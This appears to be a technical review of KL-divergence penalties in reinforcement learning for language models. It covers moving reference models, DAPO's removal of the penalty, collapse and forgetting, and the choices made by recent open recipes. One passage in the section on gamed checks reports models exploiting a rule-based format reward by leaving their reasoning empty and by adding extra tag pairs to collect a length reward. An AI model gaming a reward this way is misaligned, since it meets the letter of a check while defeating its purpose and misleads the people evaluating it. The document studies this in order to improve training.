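Zhang and colleagues automate the reset. Their program copies the policy into the reference every K optimizer steps, or whenever a running average of the per-token KL passes a target κ. Because the reference also generated the data, the program can store its log probabilities with the samples and doesn't need to keep a second model in memory. With responses of up to 4,000 tokens, their best version finished at 44.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.6% for DAPO and 34.6% for GRPO. They didn't test the same loss with a fixed reference, so the contribution of the moving reference is unknown.

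The target κ limits the divergence between one reset and the next, but small steps can again add up to a large drift. For normal distributions with equal variance, if the mean shifts ten times in the same direction, by 0.1 nats each time, the final distribution is 10 nats from the first.

In the method of Zhang and Ba, the reference moves continuously. Its weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's weights θ:

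θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

They recommend η = 0.99 with one update every ten training steps, so the reference mostly reflects roughly the last thousand steps. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model as the NVIDIA team on 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 43.0% before training, 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with the moving average. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts also rose.

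In their search-engine task, how they computed the KL mattered more than which model they used as the reference. With the moving average in place, replacing k3 with a forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), computed over the top 32 tokens at each position raised the score from 34.8% to 42.3%. This gain was about twice that from the moving average itself. The reverse KL, computed the same way, reached only 36.4%, but it caught up once they added a term that favours higher entropy.

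Zhang and Ba also analyse the gap Δ between the policy's weights and the reference's. Suppose the reward gradient g stays roughly constant. Let α be the learning rate, and let λ measure how strongly the policy's output distribution responds to a change of weights in one particular direction. In that direction,

Δ_{t+1} = (η − αβλ) Δ_t + αg

The gap stays bounded if αβλ is below 1 + η for the most sensitive direction, and it settles at αg/(1 − η + αβλ). Putting this value into the policy's update gives the distance the policy moves at each step:

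αg · (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ)

With a fixed reference, η is 1, this distance is zero, and the policy comes to rest where the penalty balances the reward. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the policy keeps moving at half its unpenalized speed for as long as the reward gradient lasts. A moving reference therefore limits the policy's speed but not its total drift.

That may be acceptable when the reward stays accurate wherever the policy goes. A learned reward usually doesn't, unless the reward model is updated too. Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels on the policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during each run. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model had seen only the original model's outputs. The reference stayed fixed in both cases, but this kind of retraining would make a moving one easier to defend.

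### The case for no penalty

*DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to align a model without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model that learns long chains of reasoning can diverge a great deal, so the restriction isn't necessary. This argument is weak, because large divergence shows that a penalty would have an effect, but not that the effect would be bad.

DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 50% on AIME 2024 without the KL penalty, while plain GRPO reached 30%. In the paper's breakdown, all 20 points come from five other changes, such as wider clipping and filtering out questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. Large-scale training evidently works without the penalty, but the paper includes no comparison that changes only the KL term, so it doesn't show that removing the penalty helped.

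*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, gives a better reason for dropping the penalty. It argues that a rule-based check, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't lose accuracy as the policy moves, which removes the main reason for the penalty. Dropping it should also save memory and computation, and possibly improve performance, according to the paper.

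Dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. In 16-bit precision, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB, and one of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 TB. Running every response through the reference also adds roughly a third to the arithmetic of a training step, not counting generation.

The other main reason to drop the penalty is exploration. This matters most for long responses, which a sequence-level penalty discourages. At 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.05, DAPO's longest responses, of 20,480 tokens, would lose about 10 units of reward, while right and wrong answers differ by only 2. The argument is weaker for GRPO, whose token-level penalty is much milder. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for extremely long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty.

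A policy trained without a penalty doesn't necessarily keep drifting from the reference model. Lambert shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the divergence rose and then fluctuated.

### Collapse, forgetting and gamed checks

Other teams found that training failed without the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without it, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent the collapse. Zhang and Ba also needed a small positive β when they trained all of a model's weights.

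Such a weak penalty is surprising in that it can matter at all. The reason may be that k3 has a very large gradient for tokens the policy has nearly stopped using. If so, the penalty would help keep the policy from abandoning tokens altogether and so losing its variety.

The ablation in *Scaling Up RL* is consistent with this explanation. Without a penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low, and adding k3 with β = 0.0001 slowed the fall. If the explanation is right, switching to an estimator with the correct gradient at the same β could remove this effect, because the correct coefficient grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

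In that ablation, DAPO's wider clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus also slowed the loss of entropy, and the final recipe combined the KL penalty with DAPO's changes. The team suggests that dropping the penalty suits base models, while a model that already reasons coherently benefits from keeping it. Later work doesn't always follow this rule, since *Ring-Zero* (2026) trains a trillion-parameter base model with the penalty.

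Some evidence for the KL penalty concerns the size of policy updates rather than distance from the original model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term got steadily worse when the reward was rare and came only at the end. The term in those experiments had a β of 0.04 and penalised divergence from the policy that had just generated the samples, which kept repeated updates on one batch from going too far.

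Forgetting is a more direct reason to stay close to the original model. Lambert describes a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier ability a model lost, with an R² of 0.96. But the same study found that on-policy reinforcement learning already favours solutions close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning can be far more destructive. In a navigation test whose rules changed after training, supervised fine-tuning cut accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

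So forgetting is a better reason to measure divergence than to penalise it. The best counterexample is the model trained to judge answers, which collapsed on chat and harmlessness when β was too small, even though its reward was rule-based.

Rule-based checks do not fully remove the worry about reward errors. In the visual-spatial experiments, a rule-based reward required the model to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags. Some responses left the reasoning empty and gave only the answer. After the team added a reward for length, some responses merely added extra pairs of tags.

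A β of 0.0001 does little to prevent this. If the reference writes such a response once in a million attempts, the penalty for always writing it is only 0.0014. To cancel out a reward of 1 for a trick that rare, β would have to be about 700 times as large, which would also suppress an equally rare correct solution. Improving the check is usually the better remedy. For example, DAPO's training set contains only problems with integer answers, so that a simple program can grade them reliably.

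### What current open models do

Recent open recipes differ mainly by the kind of task. The table includes GLM-5 and the Kimi models as Lambert describes them.

| Model or recipe | Trained for | KL penalty to a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Several domains | Yes, with a strength that varies by domain; weak or absent in some mathematics training |
| Ring-Zero (July 2026) | Reasoning, from a base model | Yes, in the first stage |
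| GLM-5 (2026) | Coding and tool use | No |
| Kimi K2 to K3 (2025–2026) | General and agentic use | No, and no reference model |
| TMax (June 2026) | Working in a computer terminal | No |

Zhang and Ba, by contrast, cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of large-scale training that keeps a KL term. They may mean an earlier model, or a penalty that keeps the model close to a recent policy.

*Ring-Zero* keeps the penalty for stability. The team worried that the numerical mismatch between its training and generation programs would compound until training collapsed, so *Ring-Zero* both corrects the importance weights and penalises divergence from the frozen reference.

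TMax provides the most direct measurement of the trade-off. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero. Instability did not appear in tasks where the model took fewer than five turns, but it grew when the model took more than ten. Long tasks, outdated samples and numerical mismatch all widen the gap between the current policy and the one that generated the data. Lambert thinks this gap now causes more failures than distance from the original model does.

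Several recipes therefore limit the gap directly. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) ignores tokens for which the two policies differ too much, measured by the difference in probability instead of the ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3, far outside PPO's usual clipping range, although the probability has changed by only 0.002. A drop from 0.9 to 0.75 is a change 75 times as large, but its ratio of 0.83 is inside that range. GLM-5 and Kimi mask tokens for a similar purpose. Like any limit on step size, these masks don't bound the total drift.

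The penalty is still most clearly justified when the reward is learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, still presents a KL penalty to the supervised model as the usual protection against exploiting errors in a reward model. Models for general use often train on both learned and verifiable rewards, and a single β doesn't suit both. DeepSeek-V3.2 sets the strength separately for each domain, which seems the most sensible response because it allows a weak penalty for mathematics without removing the penalty where a learned model scores the output.
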